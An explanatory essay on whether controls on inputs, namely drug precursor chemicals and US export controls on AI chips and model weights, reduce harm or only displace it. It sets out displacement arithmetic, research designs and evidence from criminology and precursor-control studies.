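# Do controls on computing power and model weights reduce dangerous AI capability or displace it?

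## What upstream controls are and what displacement means

An upstream control restricts an input to a harmful activity, rather than the activity itself or its product. For decades, governments have placed such controls on chemicals used to make illegal drugs and explosives. Since October 2022, the United States has also placed them on the advanced chips that developers need to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). How much good these controls do is uncertain, as one episode from the drug market shows. In 1995, US authorities closed two companies that were diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers, and methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by half. But Dobkin and Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the market had largely recovered within 18 months. Restricting AI chips or models may likewise reduce the world's dangerous capability, or it may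 leave much the same capability in the hands of suppliers the government can no longer monitor.

Displacement is the return of restricted activity through another supplier, place, method or product. It is usually partial. The displacement share is the fraction of the lost supply that comes back by other routes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a control takes 100 kilograms a month off a market and new suppliers bring back 60, the share is 0.6 and the market is still 40 kilograms a month short. The share can change over time, so any figure needs a date. Judging by hospital admissions, the share in California was low in the second half of 1995 and close to 1 by the end of 1996.

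### Why governments go after inputs

The last step of a harmful activity tends to be the hardest to catch, since a drug laboratory can fit in a kitchen and a cyberattack can start from any laptop. Inputs are easier to track, at least where lawful businesses sell them in bulk. When the first US chemical control law took effect in August 1989, American companies were the main source of the tons of chemicals that cocaine producers in the Andes used, according to *U.S. Chemical Control*, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's history of the policy. No one had to find a laboratory to apply the law, which required companies to keep records and report imports and exports of 20 chemicals, as well as of tablet presses and capsule-filling machines.

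*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, describes how controlling a precursor chemical should reduce harm. Less of the chemical reaches producers, so the drug becomes scarcer and more expensive, people buy less of it, and fewer of them overdose. Any of these steps can fail. In the review, some of the regulations that failed covered chemicals producers were not using, some affected only small operations, and some were in place when suppliers found new sources or routes. Only the last of these is displacement, since controlling a chemical that producers don't use leaves them with nothing to replace.

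Acting so far from the harm also has a drawback, because most of the chemicals have legitimate industrial uses. For that reason, the DEA prefers to call them "regulated" and keeps "controlled" for the drugs themselves, which face much stricter rules. Advanced chips raise the same difficulty, since most buyers want them for ordinary commercial work. People with harmful aims can also use any channel that a regulator leaves open for lawful trade.

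Drug policy divides the chemicals into two classes. A precursor becomes part of the final drug or explosive, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. An essential chemical is necessary for production but does not end up in the product; potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use, is the standard example. (Since 1994 US law has had the duller names "List I" and "List II".)

### Chips, training and weights

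A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them to the user's input. In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, defined weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

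Training finds those numbers. The computer works through an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. No other stage of development takes as much computing. Developers measure this computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Bureau's 2025 definition covered only models that had taken more than 10^26 of these operations to train and whose makers kept the weights private.

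Running a model means applying its finished weights to a new request. One request takes very little computing power compared with training, but a popular service answers millions of them and runs many copies of the model at once, so a shortage of chips limits the use of a model as well as its training.

Compute is the computing power used for both jobs. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, mostly descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a very fast memory that only a few companies make. In drug policy terms, compute is closer to an essential chemical than to a precursor. Training requires chips, but no part of a chip ends up in the weights, so taking the chips away afterwards does not undo the training.

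How a developer releases a model determines who can control it later. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them.

### The case for controlling compute

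Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of the argument that governments can govern AI through its hardware, though they credit a less detailed work by T. Hwang from 2018. They identify three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), all of which require skilled people. They argue that compute is by far the easiest of the three to control, and they give four reasons.

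Large-scale AI is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller or customs officer can keep from someone. They are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one is. Analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating the design and fabrication of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, selling the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because blocking them affects everyone downstream.

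Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control than chips because they are files and ideas. Copying them costs almost nothing, the original owner keeps them, and nobody can recall the copies. Much training data comes from the public internet. Algorithms can advance without extra hardware. For example, Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly the data and compute already available. Producing a model's weights takes a great deal of compute but passing them on takes hardly any, so a control on chips can affect who trains a model and still do little about who ends up holding it.

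The argument probably depends most on supply being concentrated, and the drug record partly supports it. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market", a conclusion Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. They doubted that the authorities could repeat it for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised. But the market disrupted in 1995 recovered despite its concentration, and a market with few suppliers today may have more in two years.

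Excludability is also weaker than it looks, because a customer can rent time on a chip in another country without possessing it. The US government proposed limits on such rentals in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records, dropped them that May, and introduced new ones in November 2026.

Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive branch of AI behind most current systems, tilts their analysis towards finding compute important. They list progress in algorithms and hardware as a limit on controls, since it lets a developer do more with the same number of chips, and they warn that some specialised models are dangerous but need little compute. They would exempt small-scale computing from controls. They also expect restrictions to give people a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or build separate supply chains, all of which are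 forms of displacement. Their case rests on more than blocking development, because governments can also use compute to see who is developing what and to steer resources towards some projects and away from others. Displacement threatens those uses too, since a developer who moves to an unregistered supplier keeps some capability and is no longer visible to the government.

### How people respond to a control

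Someone who loses access to an input has a limited number of things to do next.

- Do without. A producer makes less or gives up, and an AI developer trains a smaller model or waits. Of all the responses this is the only one with no displacement in it.
- Buy elsewhere. When exports of American chemicals fell after 1989, cocaine traffickers developed new sources in other parts of the world, according to the DEA. For chips, this means smuggling them or renting them abroad. Buying through a different company belongs here too. The Chinese firm Huawei, which was under US export restrictions, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The US never put Honor on its list, and Honor went back to licensing American technology, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.
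- Change the method. The same product may be possible with a different input, or with less of the restricted one. Methamphetamine producers moved from bulk ephedrine to over-the-counter tablets, and then to related medicines that the law did not yet cover. An AI developer can use more of a weaker chip that is still legal, or find an algorithm that needs less computing. Another option is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its ability.
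- Make the input at home. Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese government has been paying for a domestic chip industry since well before the 2022 controls.
- Switch to another product. Drug users may take up a different drug. A company that cannot train a leading model may build on an open-weight one that somebody else has released.

A single control can produce both a real reduction and several kinds of displacement. In the same year, a developer short of chips may rent some abroad, buy some domestic ones and train a smaller model than it wanted. Some responses also take much longer than others, since a developer might find a new seller in weeks but a country needs many years to build a chip industry. A regulator who looks only at the first response to appear will overestimate or underestimate the control's effect.

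Lawmakers respond in turn, and the DEA's history is largely a series of such responses. Congress restricted bulk chemicals in 1988. Producers turned to ephedrine tablets, so Congress extended the law to cover them in 1993. Producers then switched to another medicine, and Congress extended the law again in 1996.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The American rules on chips have grown in a similar way, with several reversals. The Congressional Research Service lists the rounds up to September 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the exact dates of the October 2022 and October 2023 rounds. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits for China, stopped and restarted. The sources for 2026 are the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for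 Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026); a Tech Times news report, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026); and a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Advanced chips for China, and equipment for making them | Congressional Research Service; CSET |
| January 2023 | The same items for Macau | Congressional Research Service |
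| 17 October 2023 | Chips just below the 2022 limits; certain uses, worldwide, on behalf of companies with a Chinese parent | Congressional Research Service; CSET |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; more chipmaking equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: chips for most of the world, and the weights of the most advanced closed models | Congressional Research Service |
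| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 (sales halted) | Becher; the Congressional Research Service gives May |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (enforcement dropped) | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | Nvidia's H20 (sales allowed again) | Becher |
| September 2025 | Chinese plants of the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix (end of their licence waiver) | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | Chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 for China (case-by-case review in place of presumed refusal) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
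| 31 May 2026 | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (licence requirement confirmed) | Tech Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies; chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Morrison Foerster |

US controls moved up the supply chain. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the United States first blocked chips, then the software and machinery for making them, and then the components of that machinery. It also extended controls to Chinese-owned companies and rented computing power in other countries.

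The May 2026 entry is disputed. According to Tech Times, an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disagreed over whether any gap had existed. A rule from October 2023 already applied to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world, which suggests that the licence requirement was not new. But Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty after May 2025 about which parts of the unenforced Diffusion Rule still applied, including parts that restated older guidance. The Bureau did not formally remove most of that rule until November 2026.

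## How to tell a reduction from a displacement

Whether any of these rules worked depends on how much supply the rule removed and how much came back by other routes. Both are hard to observe, and the people who restore supply usually try to hide it.

### The arithmetic

Call the amount that a control removes from the old channel L. Amounts R1, R2 and so on then return through other routes, such as a foreign seller or a homemade substitute. The displacement share, D, and the net reduction are then:

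D = (R1 + R2 + …) / L

Net reduction = L × (1 − D)

All amounts need the same unit and period, such as kilograms a month or H100-equivalents a year. L is what the old channel would have supplied without the control, minus what it supplies now. If sales were growing anyway, comparing current supply with the month before the control underestimates L.

In a hypothetical market, a control removes 60 units a month. New suppliers replace 25 of them and home production replaces another 10. D, the share of the removed supply that returns, is 35/60, or 58%, and the market remains 25 units a month short.

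Harm needs a further step, because a returned unit may do more damage than the one it replaces. A drug made by an improvised method may poison more people, and an AI developer who has moved out of a government's sight may be harder to stop. Let h0 be the harm that one unit from the old channel does, and h1, h2 and so on the harm from one unit by each new route. Harm falls only if

L × h0 > R1 × h1 + R2 × h2 + …

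In the example, harm falls only if the 35 returned units are on average less than about 1.7 times (60/35) as harmful as the old ones. Suppose the 25 units from new suppliers are as harmful as the old ones, but each of the 10 homemade units is four times as harmful. The control then removes 60 units' worth of harm and the returned units add 65 (25 + 40), so harm rises slightly even though supply falls by 25 units.

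The break-even figure is 1/D, where D is the displacement share. If D is 20%, the substitutes would have to be five times as harmful as what they replace to cancel the benefit, but if D is 90%, they would only have to be about 1.1 times as harmful. So when most people get around a control, substitutes that are only slightly worse can cancel its benefit.

Substitutes can also be milder, so harm can fall even if D is 100%. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, pointed out that displacement is sometimes "benign", for instance when less serious crimes replace more serious ones. It also matters whose harm one counts. Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, retell a story in which an adviser warned a European interior minister that preventing a crime in one place might just move it. The minister replied, "Try to displace it as far as the border."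 That might be a success for the minister's own country, but the world total would not change.

The formula leaves out the burden a control places on lawful buyers. It also treats harm as proportional to quantity, which is a fair approximation for kilograms of a drug but a rougher one for computing power, because an AI model's abilities do not grow in proportion to the computing power it uses.

### What decides how much comes back

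A shortage raises the price, which attracts other sellers and puts off some buyers until the gap closes. D depends on which group responds more. Suppose each extra dollar in the invented market brings in 7 units from other sellers and cuts demand by 5. To close a gap of 60 units, the price has to rise by $5. Other sellers then supply 35 units and the other 25 go unbought, which gives the 58% above. If buyers were more determined, and each extra dollar cut demand by only 1 unit, the price would rise by $7.50 and D would be 88%.

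The cost of substitutes works through the same mechanism. If anyone could make unlimited amounts of a substitute for $2 more than the old price, the price could rise by only $2. Buyers of 10 units would drop out, other sellers would bring in 14 units and the substitute would supply the remaining 36. So 50 of the 60 lost units would return, and D would be 83%. If the substitute were more expensive, or few people knew how to make it, fewer units would return and D would be lower.

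Drug users cut back when prices rise. *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reported that the best estimates at the time implied that a 10% rise in the price of cocaine would cut consumption by between 5.9% and 25%. Even the lowest estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that addicts will pay anything. That claim also doesn't account for people who have not yet started using drugs and long-term users who are tired of living that way.

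D usually rises with time because substitutes take time to arrange. Windle and Farrell list what traffickers have to replace when enforcement forces them to move: contacts, routes, staff, security and working methods. Some traffickers replace these at considerable cost, some carry on at a lower level, and some give up. A control that looks successful in its first year can therefore look like a failure by its third.

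There are exceptions both early and late. Stocks can fill the whole gap at first, so the shortage appears only when they run out. Buyers may also find it easier to do without as the months pass, which lowers D again.

### Comparing with a world that did not happen

L is hard to measure because nobody observes the market without the control. During the 1980s the US government spent much more on drug enforcement, yet the price of a pure gram of cocaine fell from nearly $400 in 1981 to around $200 by 1998, mostly in the 1980s. Many commentators concluded that enforcement had failed. The National Research Council replied that the two trends were not enough to establish this, because smugglers may have gained experience, labour may have become cheaper and demand may have shifted. The price might have fallen further without enforcement.

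Windle and Farrell go further and argue that growing trade and travel would have enlarged the drug market far more if the police had done nothing, which they call the containment hypothesis. This is plausible, but they concede that nobody can know how large the market would have been without enforcement. A market can grow whether enforcement is containing it or failing, so growth alone is weak evidence for either.

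Researchers have three main ways of estimating the missing comparison.

In an **interrupted time series**, the researcher takes regular measurements, projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break when the control begins. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of precursor controls, 24 of which used this design. It suits national laws because they leave no unaffected part of the country for comparison, but another event at the same time can produce the same break. Giommoni and colleagues judged that risk high in seven studies.

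Cocaine prices around 1990 show how hard it can be to isolate a policy's effect. Prices rose sharply between mid-1989 and mid-1990, shortly after the first Bush administration began its war on drugs. It was the largest jump in 15 to 20 years, but prices were back at their old level by late 1991. The rise also roughly coincided with the dismantling of the Medellín cartel in Colombia, and the National Research Council saw no way to separate the two causes.

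Even when no other event coincides with a control, buyers who know it is coming may stock up, which inflates the "before" figures and delays the shortage. The series of measurements can also be too short. Giommoni and colleagues accepted studies with as few as three measurements on each side of the control. Three monthly measurements after the 1995 methamphetamine closures would have covered the shortage but not the recovery.

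**Controlled before-and-after studies** compare the change in a place with the control to the change in a similar place without it, so that events affecting both cancel out. Only two of the 26 precursor studies had this design, though some of the time series also included comparison groups. Giommoni and colleagues single out two studies that used the fact that American states restricted cold medicines at different times.

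Comparing an area that has a control with one that doesn't can overstate the control's effect, because displaced activity may move to the comparison area. Suppose two states each have 100 units of a drug, and a control in one of them removes 60, of which 35 reappear in the other. The first state now has 40 units and the second has 135. A researcher who subtracts one from the other gets an effect of 95, but the true fall across both states is 25. If the control instead reduces activity in the comparison area too, the comparison understates the effect.

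In **structural models of substitution**, the researcher writes down how buyers and sellers respond to prices and risks, estimates the strength of each response, and calculates what the market would look like with and without the control. This method does not need a break in the data. Of the three designs, only this one can produce a separate figure for each route, or a forecast for a control that no government has yet tried. It also depends the most on assumptions. A model cannot include a recipe or a trade route that its author has not thought of, and responses estimated in a calm market may not hold in a severe shortage. Economic theory predicts that enforcement reduces supply but, as the National Research Council stressed, not by how much.

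Even in a simpler calculation, the result can depend mostly on an assumption. In a 1997 study, the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, assumed that cocaine prices would have stayed level without interdiction in the producing countries, and would have fallen along a smooth curve without interdiction either there or along the smuggling routes. It then credited interdiction with the whole difference between those assumed prices and the real ones. The National Research Council, which assessed the study, cites it as an example of how the conclusion depends on the assumed path of prices.

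### Why one indicator is not enough

Suppose police find half as many drug laboratories in the year after a chemical control takes effect. Producers may be making less, or they may have moved production abroad or become better at hiding it. The police may also have searched less. The count would be the same in each case, but D could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

Other indicators help to narrow this down. If production fell and nothing replaced it, the drug should become more expensive or less pure, and fewer users should end up in hospital. If production moved abroad, price and purity may hardly change, and border seizures may go up. If laboratories were merely better hidden, none of these figures need change. Giommoni and colleagues found ten studies that used hospital care, eight that used price, six that used laboratory detections and five that used purity. Hospital records are useful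 because they reflect what people actually took, wherever it came from. For the same reason, they give only the net result, and a researcher cannot tell from them which route the returned supply took.

Seizures are an especially misleading measure of how much enforcement reduces supply. A trafficker who loses a shipment may replace it, so supply falls by less than the amount seized, or perhaps not at all. The loss may also scare the trafficker into cancelling later shipments, in which case supply falls by more. The National Research Council concluded that nobody should judge enforcement by seizures alone.

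### What criminologists have found about displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement far longer than anyone has studied chip controls, mostly by asking whether crime moves when police or property owners make it harder in one place. By the early 1990s, evidence had accumulated against the idea that it moves almost automatically. Many criminologists had once expected this because they thought a person's disposition causes crime, so an offender blocked from one opportunity would turn to another. Clarke and Weisburd cite German laws requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Thieves without helmets became conspicuous, and motorcycle thefts fell with no substantial rise in thefts of cars or bicycles. The removal of the poison from household gas in England and Wales is a closer parallel to an upstream control. Suicides involving that gas ended, with no substantial shift to other methods.

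Clarke and Weisburd also named the opposite of displacement, a "diffusion of benefits", in which a measure reduces crime beyond its target. In one of their examples, a bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell across the whole fleet, apparently because children did not know which buses had cameras. They call this deterrence because the offenders overestimated the risk of being caught. Offenders can also decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort, which Clarke and Weisburd call discouragement. On one British housing estate, the authorities removed coin-fed gas and electricity meters from homes that burglars had already robbed. Burglary fell in the other homes too, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash. In the formula, diffusion makes R negative, because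 another route shrinks along with the old one.

The standard review of the evidence is Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They collected 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, and counted how often researchers who looked for displacement or diffusion found it. The figures below come from *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police forces by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

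| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the proportion of tests that found any displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime was displaced, so it is not an estimate of D. In the 13 studies with data suitable for measuring size, Guerette and Bowers found that displacement was on average smaller than the direct gain. That implies a D below 100% but doesn't narrow it further. Almost half the tests in the table concern movement from place to place, while only 49 concern a change of method, which is what a drug producer does when switching to an unregulated chemical.

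Later reviews mostly agree. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered larger areas and found no significant overall displacement or diffusion. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of concentrated policing at high-crime spots and found that benefits were more likely to spread to neighbouring streets than crime was to move there. One exception was Philadelphia, where foot patrols cut violent street crime by 23% and pushed some of it nearby, though less than they prevented.

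The strongest challenge comes from an experiment in Bogotá. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city to assign 1,919 streets at random to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. For eight months, the streets assigned extra patrols got 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. To keep displaced crime from distorting the comparison, the researchers grouped the other streets by their distance from the treated ones.

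They estimated that the programme prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime citywide rose by about 800, or 2%. Taken literally, this means about 900 crimes appeared elsewhere for 100 prevented, a displacement share of 900%. That is hard to believe, and the margin of error for the citywide change includes zero. The upper limit on the benefit is more secure. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the published version, rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

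The Bogotá study also shows how smaller studies could miss displacement. The increase in crime on any one street was tiny and mattered only because there were tens of thousands of nearby streets. The typical earlier study had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group, and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Blattman and colleagues argue that the earlier studies, even taken together, could not rule out large displacement.

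The type of crime also mattered. The researchers estimated that property crime in Bogotá rose by 990 cases and violent crime fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. The researchers suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and tries another, while someone who avoids a fight may never return to it. They cite work from Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise expects more displacement when offenders want money, know the alternatives and have other opportunities nearby. That description fits a chemical broker or a chip smuggler much better than a child on a bus, so the low rates in the general reviews probably understate displacement in the trade in controlled goods.

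Even so, people can get around a measure without cancelling its benefit. Blattman and colleagues mention an Indian experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints, in which drivers took other roads. Braga and colleagues report in their review that night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% under the same programme.

Displacement over long distances is the hardest kind to rule out. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to places that keep no usable data, and Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease's point that even total displacement would be undetectable if it scattered across enough places and kinds of crime. In a market, new producers far away can replace the old ones, and a researcher who checked only the neighbouring fields would miss them. When Turkey largely stopped illicit opium production in the 1970s, higher prices seem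 to have encouraged growers elsewhere. Windle and Farrell describe a similar suggestion that Thailand's decline may have stimulated production in Laos and perhaps later in Afghanistan.

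## When removing a chemical reduced drug supply

Chemical controls have produced some of the largest measured falls in drug supply, but they have often had no effect. In the widest review of the evidence, Giommoni and colleagues (2025) judged 14 of 37 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Nearly all were laws or regulations, but two were closures of companies that had been diverting chemicals to drug producers.

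### What the reviewers counted as a success

The reviewers searched 13 databases up to February 2024 and went through more than 11,000 results. They kept quantitative studies of how a chemical regulation affected a drug's supply, its use or the harm from it. Each study's design also had to meet the minimum standards of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Randomised trials were eligible, but the search found none.

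Giommoni and colleagues rated most of the studies at low risk of bias, except for the risk that some other event caused the change. The gaps in the collection are probably a bigger problem. Twenty of the 26 studies are from the United States, and 23 deal with methamphetamine. None deals with fentanyl, and the most recent rule studied dates from 2010. None of the researchers examined enforcement in depth, so a strong result might reflect a well-designed rule or energetic policing.

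The reviewers did not average the results because the rules, drugs and measurements differed so much. For the same reason, 14 out of 37 is not the chance that the next control will work.

The number of effective measures also depends on how one defines success. Four of the 14 are American state limits on cold medicine sales, which qualify because police found fewer laboratories. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription in 2010, laboratory seizures fell by 50% according to one study and 77% according to another, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that such state laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. It also found no change in price or consumption, which suggests that other sources replaced what the laboratories had produced.

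The reviewers seem to have judged cocaine controls more strictly. They classed a 1992 rule on solvents as a failure although cocaine seizures fell by 29%, and a 1995 rule as a failure although the price rose by 25% afterwards. If a fall in laboratory seizures alone does not count as success, at most ten of the 37 interventions worked.

### The strongest cases

One team, led by James Cunningham, produced 12 of the 26 studies, including the only one on heroin and two of the three on cocaine. All 12 use interrupted time series, and in most the team also checks a series that the rule should not affect, usually for another drug.

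The table gives the largest results, as Giommoni and colleagues report them. The 1995 figures come from Dobkin and Nicosia, and the rest come from Cunningham's team.

| Control | Drug | Price | Purity | Use or harm | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical diversion law, 1989 | Heroin | +93% | −40% | Not measured | 2–5 years |
| US chemical diversion law, 1989 | Cocaine | +36% | −4% | Not measured | 1–2 years |
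| Supplier closures, California, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Tripled | From 90% to 20% | Hospital admissions −50% | 4 months (price); about 18 months (the rest) |
| US sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | +100% | −35% | Past-year users −32% | Little recovery in 5–8 years |
| Supplier closure, Mexico, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Not measured | Not measured | Treatment admissions in Mexico −56%; past-year users in the US −35% | About 7 years (US users, partial recovery) |

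The 1989 law covered ingredients for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine at once. The heroin study had no comparison series, so it cannot by itself rule out another shock to the heroin trade. Comparing drugs gives better evidence. Although cocaine and methamphetamine reached American users through different supply chains, both also became scarcer, while marijuana, which needs no such chemicals, did not. A 2005 rule provides a check on the method. It limited mixtures containing acetic anhydride, the main heroin-making chemical that the 1989 law had restricted. Producers apparently were not using these mixtures, and heroin's price, purity and seizures did not change.

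The cocaine result is less certain. The 36% rise appears to be the 1989–90 jump that the National Research Council could not separate from the break-up of the Medellín cartel. The break-up doesn't explain why heroin also became scarcer. A general enforcement drive might, though one would then expect it to have affected marijuana too.

**The 1995 closures.** Dobkin and Nicosia studied a more sharply defined event and tracked more indicators. Besides the changes in the table, admissions to drug treatment fell by 35% and the share of arrested people testing positive for methamphetamine fell by 55%. Positive tests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so there is little sign that users switched to those drugs. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* notes that the price rise was brief. Purity took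 longer to recover, so for a while buyers paid roughly the old price for a weaker drug.

Giommoni and colleagues list a federal law of August 1995 as a separate success. Its estimated effects are almost identical to those of the closures shortly before it. Hospital admissions in California fell by 48% by one estimate and 50% by the other, arrests by 51% and 50%, and purity by 68 and 70 percentage points. The two sets of researchers may well have measured the same collapse and credited it to different causes.

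American production and exports of sodium permanganate, which can replace the potassium permanganate restricted by the 1989 law, surged in the early 2000s. In December 2006 the government added sodium permanganate to the list of regulated chemicals, which required distributors to register and keep records. The number of people who had used cocaine in the past year then fell by 1.9 million, according to *Regulating Availability of Cocaine and Meth Ingredients Helped Reduce Drug Use*, a summary on drugfree.org. If the rule caused that fall, it had a larger effect than most drug enforcement.

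In 2007, Mexican authorities shut down a pharmaceutical company that they accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor. Treatment admissions fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. Past-month use in the United States fell by 45% according to the table in the 2025 review, or 43% according to its abstract. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) also gives 45%. The number of users had partly recovered by 2013 but was still lower than before the closure when the data ended in 2014.

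The closure came in the middle of a series of Mexican measures. The government had begun cutting pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, after which treatment admissions fell by about 12% in Mexico and 11% in Texas. The number of American users did not fall, and Giommoni suggests that admissions fell partly because the drug was weaker, since the share of the most potent form among drug samples had dropped by 40%. In the earlier formula, this is a fall in harm per unit (h).

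### What the successful controls had in common

Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the successful controls removed an ingredient that producers could not do without. Most of the clear successes also came at the wholesale level, where there are far fewer sellers to watch than there are pharmacies. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Portland newspaper *The Oregonian*, reports that only nine factories worldwide made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. A methamphetamine producer turned away by one shop can try another, but has few alternatives if the factories and their large customers stop selling.

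In 2008 Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for almost every purpose, but Cunningham's team found no effect in the United States and only a 15% fall in treatment admissions in Mexico. Closing one company the year before had a much larger effect. By 2008 there may have been little left to remove, because the government had already cut imports and the biggest diverter was gone. The share of the illegal supply that passes through the target seems to matter more than the strictness of the rule.

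The lack of a ready substitute is harder to demonstrate, because producers' options usually become visible only when they use them. The 2006 rule may have closed off the last convenient alternative, which would explain why cocaine supply hardly recovered afterward, though it had recovered within one to two years of the 1989 law. But the surge in sodium permanganate came a decade after that first recovery, so it cannot explain how supply recovered in the early 1990s. The most likely explanation is that producers found new foreign sources of the original chemicals, which the DEA described.

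Giommoni and colleagues think cocaine and heroin supplies recover more slowly than methamphetamine supplies because their producers have fewer usable chemicals and depend on crops, so they cannot relocate as easily. A methamphetamine producer can move to another building or country and has several other ways to make the drug. In the reviewers' summary, disruptions to methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years, compared with two to five years for heroin after 1989 and at least seven years for cocaine after 2006.

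This is plausible, but the evidence is more mixed than the summary. After the 1989 law, the effects on methamphetamine in California lasted up to three years, longer than the effects on cocaine. After a 1997 law closed further gaps, methamphetamine hospital admissions in three western states partly rebounded within a year but were still below their old level eight years later. The 2007 closure reduced the number of American methamphetamine users for about seven years. For cocaine, the contrast depends entirely on the effect of the 2006 rule, which is the result other researchers have found hardest to believe.

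### Doubts about the Cunningham studies

The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins called the team's cocaine study the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" and said that if it was not, it must be wrong. Few people tried to determine which it was. The paper had 23 citations when Giommoni reviewed the team's work in 2024.

Giommoni's main objection is that the effects appeared too soon. Chemical dating of seized cocaine suggests that it takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet Cunningham's team found that price and purity changed as soon as the rules took effect. The team explains this by saying that producers had no stockpiles of the chemicals, so dealers in New York adjusted at once when producers in Colombia ran short. That might be true of methamphetamine, which has a shorter supply chain, but it is less convincing for cocaine,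 because cocaine made before the shortage was still on its way. Even a six-month delay would move the expected effect to a different part of the series, and the estimates would need redoing.

Colombia also changed its anti-drug strategy in 2006. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister that July and shifted the effort from destroying coca plants to attacking laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60% and the number of laboratories shut down rose by 26%. This could have caused a shortage in the United States from 2007 onwards even without a chemical rule, and Giommoni thinks the team dismissed such explanations too quickly.

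The Mexican and Canadian studies also have problems. The team dated the start of Mexico's controls to November 2005 in two papers but to January 2005 in a third, where January matched a sharp break in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of manipulation but asked for an explanation. The purity of American methamphetamine rose by 16 and 14 percentage points after two Canadian rules in 2003, then fell by 14 points after another in 2004. Canadian hospital admissions rose by about 20% after each of the last two rules. The researchers suggested that larger, more skilled producers may have replaced small ones, but other research had found a growing number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada.

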